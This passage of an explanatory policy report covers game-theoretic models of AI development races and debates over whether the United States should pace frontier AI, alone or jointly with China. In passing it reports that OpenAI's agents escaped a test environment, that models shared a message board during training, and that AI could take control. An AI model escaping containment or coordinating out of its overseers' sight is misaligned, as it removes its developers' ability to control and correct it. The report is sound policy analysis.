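| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
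| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams always increases the danger or leaves it unchanged, and more teams usually increase it. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. When µ, the importance of skill, is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk of an accident from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

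In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also found that the number of companies matters. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safer when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind, because they then gain less from taking risks. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the other quantities. With two teams, µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both.

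These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for AI and the model leaves out much of a real race. In the model, teams choose their safety level only once, precautions always slow a team down, and the team with the highest score always wins.

### When luck helps to decide the winner

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where "lead" is its score minus the other state's and m is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 55 percent of the time if m is 2 and 99 percent if m is 50.

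More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few precautions greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. People who say that a single month could settle the contest between the United States and China are describing a very decisive race. If they are right, both countries have especially strong reasons to neglect safety.

Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. Rivals that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart or cut corners if they are close. In the main numerical example, knowing both sides' capabilities makes the race safer than knowing only one's own when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher.

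Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the imaginary missile gap of the 1950s, which led the United States to build missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons, however, didn't set off an arms race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases don't test it.

American and Chinese AI developers know more about each other than the missile builders did, since anyone can test a released model, but they can only guess how capable each other's unreleased models are. Those guesses matter because, in the race model, a country that wrongly thinks it is behind may take risks that its real position doesn't call for.

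### When safety research encourages risk-taking

Making a technology safer can lead people to use it sooner. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time and decide when to use it. If competitors are holding back the riskiest version, research that makes it safer may lead them to deploy it. This effect, called risk compensation, can cancel or even reverse the benefit of the research.

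Suppose a company can release either a cautious version of its AI, with a 2 percent risk of disaster and a 50 percent chance of beating its rival, or a powerful version with an 80 percent chance of winning. If the company thinks losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster, the powerful version is worth releasing only when its risk of disaster is below about 11 percent.

When the powerful version carries a 15 percent risk, the company releases the cautious version, which carries a 2 percent risk. If safety research cuts the powerful version's risk to 10 percent, the company switches to it, and the world's risk rises from 2 to 10 percent. The research would make the world safer only if it cut the powerful version's risk below 2 percent.

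The opposite happens if the company hates losing more. If it thought losing was 60 percent as bad as a disaster, it would release the powerful version even at a 15 percent risk, and the same research would only reduce the danger. Safety research is therefore most clearly useful when the companies in a race would take large risks even without it.

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 had some of this structure, because the model's safeguards made its public release possible. Whether the total danger rose depends on how well the safeguards worked.

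### When does a larger lead make a race safer?

A larger lead always helps in the 2013 model when the teams know each other's capabilities, but it doesn't always help in later models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits unless it catches up. A highly hostile follower that is closer to the leader may gamble on technology it doesn't yet understand, because that is its best chance of winning. If that follower catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, so the shared risk can fall.

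*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible whenever the best AI is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the companies can keep to a safe pace out of self-interest, and it is no longer stable for both to race. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

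In one of their intermediate examples, a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both are better off. If the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than it would have by racing from the start, so it races when it expects no cooperation.

A leader may also keep racing because its AI is too far ahead of safety research. Waiting for the research to catch up would then cost too much in lost profits, and the leader's existing AI would remain dangerous in the meantime. A leader can be far ahead of its rivals and still be unable to control what it has built.

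The table combines the conditions from these models.

| | A larger lead tends to make the race safer | A larger lead may not help, or may increase the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's beliefs | It knows that it is ahead | It wrongly thinks that it is behind |
| The leader's behaviour | It gives up speed for safety | It uses the lead to get further ahead |
| The follower | It is too weak, or not hostile enough, to gamble | It is hostile and capable enough to gamble |
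| Safety research | It is close behind the leader's AI | It is far behind the leader's AI |

None of the models gives these thresholds in months. Chinese developers are a few months behind and can build powerful AI, so they don't resemble the follower that is too weak to take risks. Whether they would take more risks if the American lead grew depends on how much their government thinks it would suffer by losing, which outsiders can't measure.

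### When do rules help?

Rules can help when every developer would prefer that all of them were careful, but each gains by being careless. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, worked out when that is the case. Careful developers in their model work at normal speed, while careless ones work v times as fast but have a chance p of a setback that wipes out their gains. If the race is short and the winner's prize is huge, developers are better off when all of them are careful if

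p > 1 − 1/v

but carefulness spreads without regulation only if

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, regulation only slows progress. Between the thresholds, it makes developers better off, and above 78 percent they are careful anyway. If carelessness makes developers just 10 percent faster, the thresholds are 9 and 70 percent. Even a small time saving then tempts everyone to take large risks, because finishing slightly sooner wins the whole prize.

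The 33 percent threshold would be a poor guide to catastrophic risks because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average benefit to the competing developers, which leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to other people. They also found that careful developers do well without regulation in long races, where steady income matters more than a distant prize.

The model in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper by Qi (2026), is the closest of these to the argument about delayed releases. Two companies improve their AI systems over time, and the first to release gets 70 percent of the market. In the paper's main numerical example, a company without competition would release at time 2.4 (in arbitrary units), when its system had reached 91 percent of its best possible quality. With a competitor, it would release at time 0.38, when quality was only 32 percent of the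 best possible.

Qi argues that a compulsory waiting period makes things worse, because if companies can't improve a model during the review, they will submit it earlier by exactly the length of the wait. A wait of 0.19 would leave the release date unchanged and cut quality from 32 to 17 percent.

That doesn't follow from Qi's own formula for profits, though it would be a serious objection to pre-release reviews if it were true. A wait that applies to everyone reduces the profits of the first and the second company by the same proportion, so it doesn't change when submitting first becomes worthwhile. Both companies would still submit at 0.38, and their models would reach the public at 0.57 with the same quality as before. Qi also concedes that a delay improves quality if companies can keep working on their models during the review.

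Qi's argument for minimum standards is stronger. A company that can't release a model until it is safe enough has little reason to rush out an unfinished one. But Qi assumes that better models are always less harmful, whereas the government intervened in 2026 because models had become better at hacking.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares more safety work with slower development in a model of three companies racing through the final stage of AI development. The race takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, reduces that chance to 54 percent. A common limit on capability research, set to maximise the companies' combined benefit, reduces it to 4 percent and lengthens the stage to 69 months.

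Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other values to make the model reproduce that speed. The comparison therefore shows how much worse racing would be if the scenario were right. Gan also notes that slower development isn't always safer. If all the danger came from using advanced AI and were the same at every stage, going slower would only prolong the dangerous period.

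### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a racing game. In each round, a player chose safe development and advanced one step, or unsafe development and advanced one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more right away, but they increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent.

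The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. When they looked for other patterns, the researchers found that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. The odds were about 80 percent higher in the fullest analysis.

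The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices in some circumstances, but this result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. More importantly, the experiment can't show that competition itself caused the risk-taking, because every pair was in a race and there was no comparison group that developed the same technology without a competitor.

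### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic provides the clearest real example of competition weakening a safety commitment. In 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous AI abilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

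Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued, according to Qi. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes risk reports, provisions for outside review, recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

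Kaplan's reasoning closely matches the 2013 model, in which a leader that is too careful loses to a more reckless team. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered such promises by AI companies worthless.

The episode shows that Anthropic changed its policy and gave competition as a reason, but not that it then tested its models less or that its old promise would have led to a pause. Competition is also a convenient excuse for dropping a rule that might have become expensive. Less than two months later, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking abilities, even though the company no longer had a blanket promise to pause.

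There was also no outside penalty for breaking the old promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) found that, in its models of short races, voluntary agreements improved results when other developers or an institution punished those who broke them.

### Has competition cut testing short?

The evidence that companies have shortened tests to beat a rival is mostly second-hand. Qi writes that Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks. Qi also repeats claims from unnamed industry sources that companies were releasing models "without a lot of holding time" and that managers had overruled employees who wanted to wait. These claims may be true, but they don't include an example of a shortened test or a resulting accident.

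Qi also points out that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models in November 2025, within 12 days by the dates given. One would expect this if each company hurried to avoid being last. The releases might also have clustered because the companies had bought similar chips at similar times, or wanted to finish before the holidays. The dates alone don't show how thoroughly the companies had tested the models.

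Frontier developers had been competing intensely for years when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, so there is no period of weaker competition with similar models for comparison. To attribute the escape to racing, an investigator would need evidence that OpenAI had skipped a precaution to save time.

### Can a leader start a race to the top?

OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model in 2026 show that a company facing competition can stop while its rivals continue. They are weaker evidence that companies stop early enough, because the pauses came after OpenAI's agents had caused trouble.

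Customers can also reward caution. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts has good reason to pay for one that follows instructions, and Jake Sullivan argued that people are slow to adopt systems they distrust. Under Qi's formula, if the first company to release got 55 percent of the market instead of 70, the companies would wait until time 1.05, and their models would reach 65 percent of the best possible quality instead of 32. Many AI customers switch easily between models, which suggests that being first may be worth less than companies think.

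Customers can only reward the kinds of safety they notice. They will quickly notice if an agent deletes their files, but they can't see a 1 percent chance that it will help someone attack a power grid. Most of the harm from such an attack would also fall on other people, so even well-informed customers would pay too little to prevent it.

Dario Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which its rivals adopt its safety practices to avoid looking worse to customers, recruits and governments. The history of safety policies like Anthropic's gives this some support. GovAI writes that these policies became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. Once a practice becomes law, careless companies have to follow it too.

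If rivals copied Anthropic's promises because they admired or feared its example, they may also copy its decision to drop one. Some critics whose views thezvi summarised asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Practices that barely slow a company down, such as publishing a safety policy or a list of test results, probably spread most easily. A pause slows a company much more. In Gan's model, when one company slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support for Amodei's call in September 2026 to pace AI development, but the three men did not have to give anything up to say so. Better evidence for a race to the top would be a rival that held back a profitable model because Anthropic had held back its own.

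## Could the United States slow down without being overtaken?

The United States could slow down alone and rely on its other advantages to stay ahead, or it could slow down together with China. In October 2026, Forethought, the research group that studied a merged AI project, published a detailed case for slowing down alone, which depends on chips.

### A lead in chips

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether the United States could do it without losing its lead. Companies might, for example, accept a cap on the compute they use for research while still serving customers. This looks feasible to Parrack because the American lead is a few months in models but several years in compute. The United States has about nine times China's total compute, and one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a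 Chinese counterpart.

Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute as another would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. The larger laboratory can run more experiments and more copies of its AI researchers at once, but the speedup is less than proportional because some experiments can't start until others have finished, and researchers working side by side often try the same idea. The estimate fits research speed rising with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87.

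The table applies the square-root rule to an American laboratory that gives up part of its research compute while its Chinese rival continues at full speed. It gives the lead in months of Chinese progress.

| Share of research compute the American laboratory uses | Compute compared with the Chinese laboratory | Research speed compared with the Chinese laboratory | Change in the lead over a year |
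|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 10 months longer |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 5 months longer |
| 29% | Equal | Equal | None |
| 14% | Half | 0.7 times | 3.5 months shorter |

On these figures, the American laboratory could move 71 percent of its research compute to safety, security or customers and keep its lead.

But the top row doesn't match what happened in 2026. American companies were mostly running at full speed, so their lead should have grown by almost a month every month, yet Chinese models kept pace with the public American frontier from January to July. One explanation is that Chinese developers learn from American releases, and copying is easier than discovering. If so, an American slowdown would slow them down too. Another is that extra compute helps less than Parrack thinks, or that American companies use much of it to serve customers.

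Under the second explanation, pacing would substantially erode the American lead. If an American laboratory needs all of its 3.5-fold advantage just to match the Chinese pace, cutting its research compute to 29 percent would roughly halve its speed, and a seven-month lead would be gone in about 15 months. That is still much longer than any review or pause of 2026.

Compute may also stop being the main limit on research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to growth in compute, but its model holds only while compute is the main limit. If AI researchers began to improve their own methods very fast on the chips they already had, a country with fewer chips but slightly better models could build a growing lead.

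Parrack adds that the United States could run far more AI than China even if their models were equally good. If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else. Taking China's total as one unit and the American total as nine, that is 8.5 units against 0.5. The multiple falls to 15 if three American companies each match China's research compute. It falls to 13 if the United States matches it only once but has seven times China's total compute, the figure given in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

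### Setbacks and security

A company that slows down might lose less time than the table suggests, and perhaps none overall, if it avoids the delays that hurrying causes. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release. According to Parrack, it has also notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

A company could plausibly make up the time lost to mild pacing by avoiding interruptions. Working at 90 percent of its usual speed, it would lose about 36 days a year. OpenAI's two announced pauses took about 25 days in total, and its largest training run was on hold for longer. At 70 percent, a company would lose about 110 days, more than it could make up by avoiding the known interruptions. Anthropic kept working when OpenAI paused, so it would have had less to gain from pacing.

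Pacing also gives companies time to protect their models from theft. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal it overnight, and cites a 2024 RAND report as evidence that AI companies were not on course to keep out a hostile government. But slower research improves security only if companies use the extra time and spare engineers for it, which a rule about research speed doesn't guarantee.

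### How the advantage could fail

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China pools its compute and the United States can't. The 3.5-fold advantage is over a single Chinese company, so it could disappear quickly. If that company has a fifth of China's compute, its American rival has 70 percent as much as all of China. A Chinese government project that merged all of the country's compute would then work about 20 percent faster than the American company, by the square-root rule. If the project merged only half, the American company would still be 18 percent faster.

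A complete merger would leave Chinese firms, hospitals and armed forces with no chips for anything else, so the second case is more realistic. The United States could respond by pooling its own, much larger supply, but American companies can't simply agree to do so. Even coordinating on a slower pace raises legal problems, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

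Export controls could also fail. If the American laboratory's compute advantage fell from 3.5 times to two, it would need half its research compute, instead of 29 percent, to match its rival. If the advantage disappeared, the laboratory couldn't slow down at all without losing ground.

Forecasters have mostly expected the US chip lead to last for some years. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. The group expected SMIC, China's main chipmaker, to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, with smuggled chips covering part of the shortage. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were closing the gap on many measures but still faced major bottlenecks.

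Better methods won't necessarily help China make up for its lack of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a method that makes training twice as efficient leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged if American companies can use it too. But *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) says democracies have only "a narrow window to pull ahead". A government that relies on its lead in chips to make pacing safe should therefore be more willing to pace for six months than for six years.

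The third danger is that the United States loses its lead by accident. Nobody can measure the lead to within a month, and China may have strong models that it hasn't released. The square-root rule suggests that a small mistake would be reversible. An American laboratory that fell two months behind could return to full speed, at 1.9 times the Chinese pace, and catch up in a little over two months. If its full speed were only 1.2 times the Chinese pace, it would need ten months.

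That estimate assumes that both sides have equally good AI researchers. If China had moved ahead, its better models would speed up its own research, and the Americans would take longer to catch up, if they caught up at all. The compute advantage therefore protects the United States well against falling slightly behind now, but less well once AI does most of the research. Pacing safely also depends on intelligence about Chinese models, so that the government notices a mistake early.

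### How long could the United States slow down alone?

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimated that the American lead was four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. The difference comes from distillation and from Chinese companies copying American research methods. If both estimates are right, Chinese developers would move at between a third and two-thirds of their present speed without American help. The group doesn't explain how it arrived at the one-year estimate, and Moonshot's record of invention suggests that a third is too low.

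The group sets out four ways to slow American development:

- **A pause.** Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, which leaves none for training. The group regards this as a stopgap.
- **Fixed shares.** Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research. They would have to publish the safety work, so a company that used it to improve its models secretly would be helping its competitors.
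- **Older models for research.** Companies could use only AI that had finished training at least nine months earlier to help build new AI. The public would then get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it for that purpose.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep it below a set level.

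The second option would slow companies severely. Suppose a company now spends 60 percent of its compute on research. Under the fixed shares, it would have 5 percent left for research, and the group assumes that the safety work would improve its models as much as spending another 5 percent on research. By the square-root rule, the company would work at about 41 percent of its old speed. If its Chinese rival didn't slow down, a seven-month lead would last about a year.

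The fourth option is the most precise in theory, but it needs assessors whose risk estimates people can trust. To illustrate it, the group supposes that the dangerous stage of development would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that AI permanently takes control. Good rules might reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. The group suggests limiting the risk to roughly 1 percent a month at each of three companies, which adds up to about 42 percent over 18 months. But if the slowdown stretched this stage to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of 60 percent, so a longer slowdown needs a stricter monthly limit.

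In September, Dario Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. According to Bauschard's summary, he argued in the same essay that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. Most 2026 estimates put that lead at less than a year. To gain a year or two, the United States would have to lengthen its lead first or persuade China to slow down as well.

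### Slowing down together

Whether an agreement could work depends on what each government wants most. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only because it fears the other will. The table ranks the outcomes of both games for each side from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the United States listed first.

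| What the two countries do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the United States races | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Only China races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the first game, a promise to hold back only works if someone can punish a country that breaks it. In the second, a government has no reason to cheat if it is sure the other will hold back.

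Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the beliefs that lead people to favour racing, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, similarly describes the motive for racing as the belief that whoever first gets powerful enough AI becomes the main arbiter of humanity's future.

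Katzke and Futerman reply that if those beliefs are true, racing is extremely dangerous for three reasons. A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack before that happens. An AI strong enough to defeat a major power may also be strong enough to escape its builders' control, and racing gives them less time to make it safe. Even if they keep control, whoever commands the system could use it against their own country's courts, elections and citizens. Winning is then worth much less than it seemed, and both governments should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence yet.

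*Please Don't Win the AI Race* illustrates the first of these dangers by reversing the roles. It imagines that China is ahead, that its public models seem about six months better than American ones, and that the United States has few informants left to find out how good the secret ones are. Few American officials would accept that without acting. The essay concludes that trying to win is "all but guaranteed" to end in catastrophe for Americans, a much stronger claim than the thought experiment supports. The Soviet Union did not attack during the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

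*The Manhattan Trap* makes a strong argument against people who expect a lead in AI to give a decisive advantage. The argument doesn't apply to those who want a lead for ordinary reasons, such as selling more software or having somewhat better drones. A race for those advantages is less dangerous, but a month's delay also matters less. Others could reject the paper's conclusion because they believe AI will be both decisive and easy to control, as Marc Andreessen might. They would still have to explain why the losing side wouldn't act before it was defeated.

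A trust dilemma can still end in a race, because if one side races, the other does better by racing too. If the numbers in the table measure how much each outcome is worth, holding back is the better choice only when the United States thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If being left behind were much worse, with a value of −2 instead of 1, the United States would have to think China more than 80 percent likely to hold back. People who expect AI to be decisive therefore have the most to gain from an agreement, but they also need the most proof before relying on one.

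### What does China want?

The public evidence suggests that Beijing has given more attention to other goals than to building superintelligence first, which American supporters of racing often assume it is trying to do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress" because they lack chips and the government has other priorities. JPMorganChase similarly describes the United States as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on wide adoption.

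A government with those priorities might give up little by agreeing to slow frontier research. But its priorities may reflect its shortage of chips, in which case they could change if it got more. Moonshot and its competitors also want to catch up with the best American models, whatever the government prioritises.

Chinese officials have become more open about the dangers of AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative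 outlet.

The party chooses what Qiushi prints deliberately, so the essay is good evidence that its leaders allow people to discuss the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence that they would accept limits, because a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the country ahead to slow down, and the essay would serve that purpose too. Limits on Chinese companies' own research would be more convincing evidence.

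China might also reject a deal that it saw as unfair. mtslive notes that Chinese leaders have already spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI. A treaty that stopped both countries where they are would preserve the American lead, but American officials would call it a surrender if the treaty let China catch up before the limits applied.

The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown without a treaty, because the Chinese government also wants AI development to be safe. China might also keep going, since an American slowdown would give its companies their best chance of taking the lead. Nobody has tested either possibility. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Washington and Beijing both "pass[ed]" when Amodei and other executives called for pacing in September.

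### Checking that both sides comply

Each country would want proof that the other had slowed down. Inspectors can count missiles, but to verify a slowdown they would need to know what a data centre's chips are doing, because a data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that serves customers.

Within the United States, the AI Futures Project would rely mainly on auditors who work inside the companies and have nearly the same access as employees. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help. The two governments would find it much harder to agree on auditors for each other's laboratories, and a government can tamper with equipment in ways that a company probably wouldn't. The group therefore wants devices that monitor the traffic between chips, and modifications that let data centres run finished models but not train new ones. Engineers would have to develop this equipment quickly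 before an agreement could depend on it.

Neither method works on a data centre that the inspectors don't know about. The risk from such "dark compute" depends on how the agreement sets its limits. Suppose each country may use 5 percent of its compute for frontier research, and China secretly uses another 10 percent of its own. China's research compute triples, which makes its research about 1.7 times as fast. But the United States has nine times as much compute as China, so its legal 5 percent is still three times what China uses. If the agreement instead limited each country to 5 percent of China's total compute, the same cheating would give China three times as much research compute as the United States.

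Percentage limits are therefore safer for the United States, but China would more easily accept equal limits as fair. Negotiators could choose something in between, but the closer the limits are to equal, the better the inspections have to be.

Another problem with a long agreement is that companies would keep buying chips they couldn't use for research. If the agreement collapsed, they could use all of those chips for research at once. The AI Futures Project calls this "dry tinder". It still thinks an agreement is worth far more than acting alone, because an agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time instead of about one year.

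IFP would start work on verification before anyone decides whether to slow down. Its 23 recommendations include a consortium of government and industry to develop the technology, prizes for inventors, and a data centre built so that outsiders can check everything it does. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways of monitoring foreign compute without the other country's help. Such monitoring would be useful even without an agreement, because it would make the United States less likely to lose its lead by accident.

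### The dispute since July

By IFP's count, more than 1,300 employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July. They asked for an international effort, so the usual objection that China would race ahead doesn't apply directly to their request. IFP found evidence for their claim that companies are moving towards fully automated AI research, but thought the letter itself gave little justification and that "pacing" could mean almost anything.

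IFP's version of pacing would begin only when automated research crossed a threshold that experts had set in advance. Until then, the government would adopt measures that are useful even if the danger never appears. One of IFP's five tests for such measures is that they shouldn't put careful companies or countries at a systematic disadvantage, which reflects the worry about China. IFP also wants tighter chip controls, partly to give the United States more time to deal with the risks. Someone who expects no runaway progress could accept this proposal, since they would expect the thresholds never to be crossed. But experts would have to choose those thresholds before the evidence is clear, which would be difficult.

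By the end of the debate over the letter, people knew more about what OpenAI's agents had done. Mowshowitz reported in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many had become far more alarmed when they learned that the company had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Rival executives backed the call within a day, according to Parekh. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had opposed slowing down, and Parekh agreed with him. Huang has a financial reason to object because Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to compete, though he would lose less than one might think if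 companies moved their chips from research to serving customers.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the second step into an outline for legislation. It includes a speed limit, under which companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would set a company back less than a pause of the same length, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. If the new model made research 20 percent faster, a 90-day wait would set the company back by about 15 days. The setback would grow as AI did more of the research, and it would recur with each big improvement.

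People on both sides often misread Amodei's position on China. He rejects stopping, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He therefore accepts that the United States needs a lead, and disputes only the claim that it would have to lose that lead by pacing. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his answer to the China objection: the United States has other ways to hold China back, its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and it must weigh the rivalry against the need for safety. To hold China back, Amodei supports three bills on chips and export controls.

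Mowshowitz agrees with that answer but thinks Anthropic's standard of safety is "still woefully inadequate". Leavy made the opposite criticism, calling the September plan a gift to China. If Parrack's figures are roughly right, that description fits a long halt much better than a speed limit combined with stricter chip controls.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies want rules that protect them from competitors. A law requiring auditors and risk reports could do that, because Anthropic can afford them more easily than a new company. The charge is weaker against the speed limit, which would mainly restrain the companies with the strongest models. It also doesn't settle whether the country would lose its lead by pacing.

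Trump has rejected a slowdown but accepted some measures that would make one possible. In early November he told Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Yet in September, during a Chinese state visit, his administration took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The White House also issued an accord on superintelligence that, by Amodei's account, recommended measures like his outside evaluators.

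The hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, and honest reports of accidents would give each side some evidence of how seriously the other takes the danger. But the hotline doesn't slow either country down or verify anything. IFP wants the two governments to also use their AI talks to write joint guidelines on rapid progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.

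In December, Amodei again warned against the United States delaying alone and said he would support a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). Inspectors could not yet verify such a freeze.
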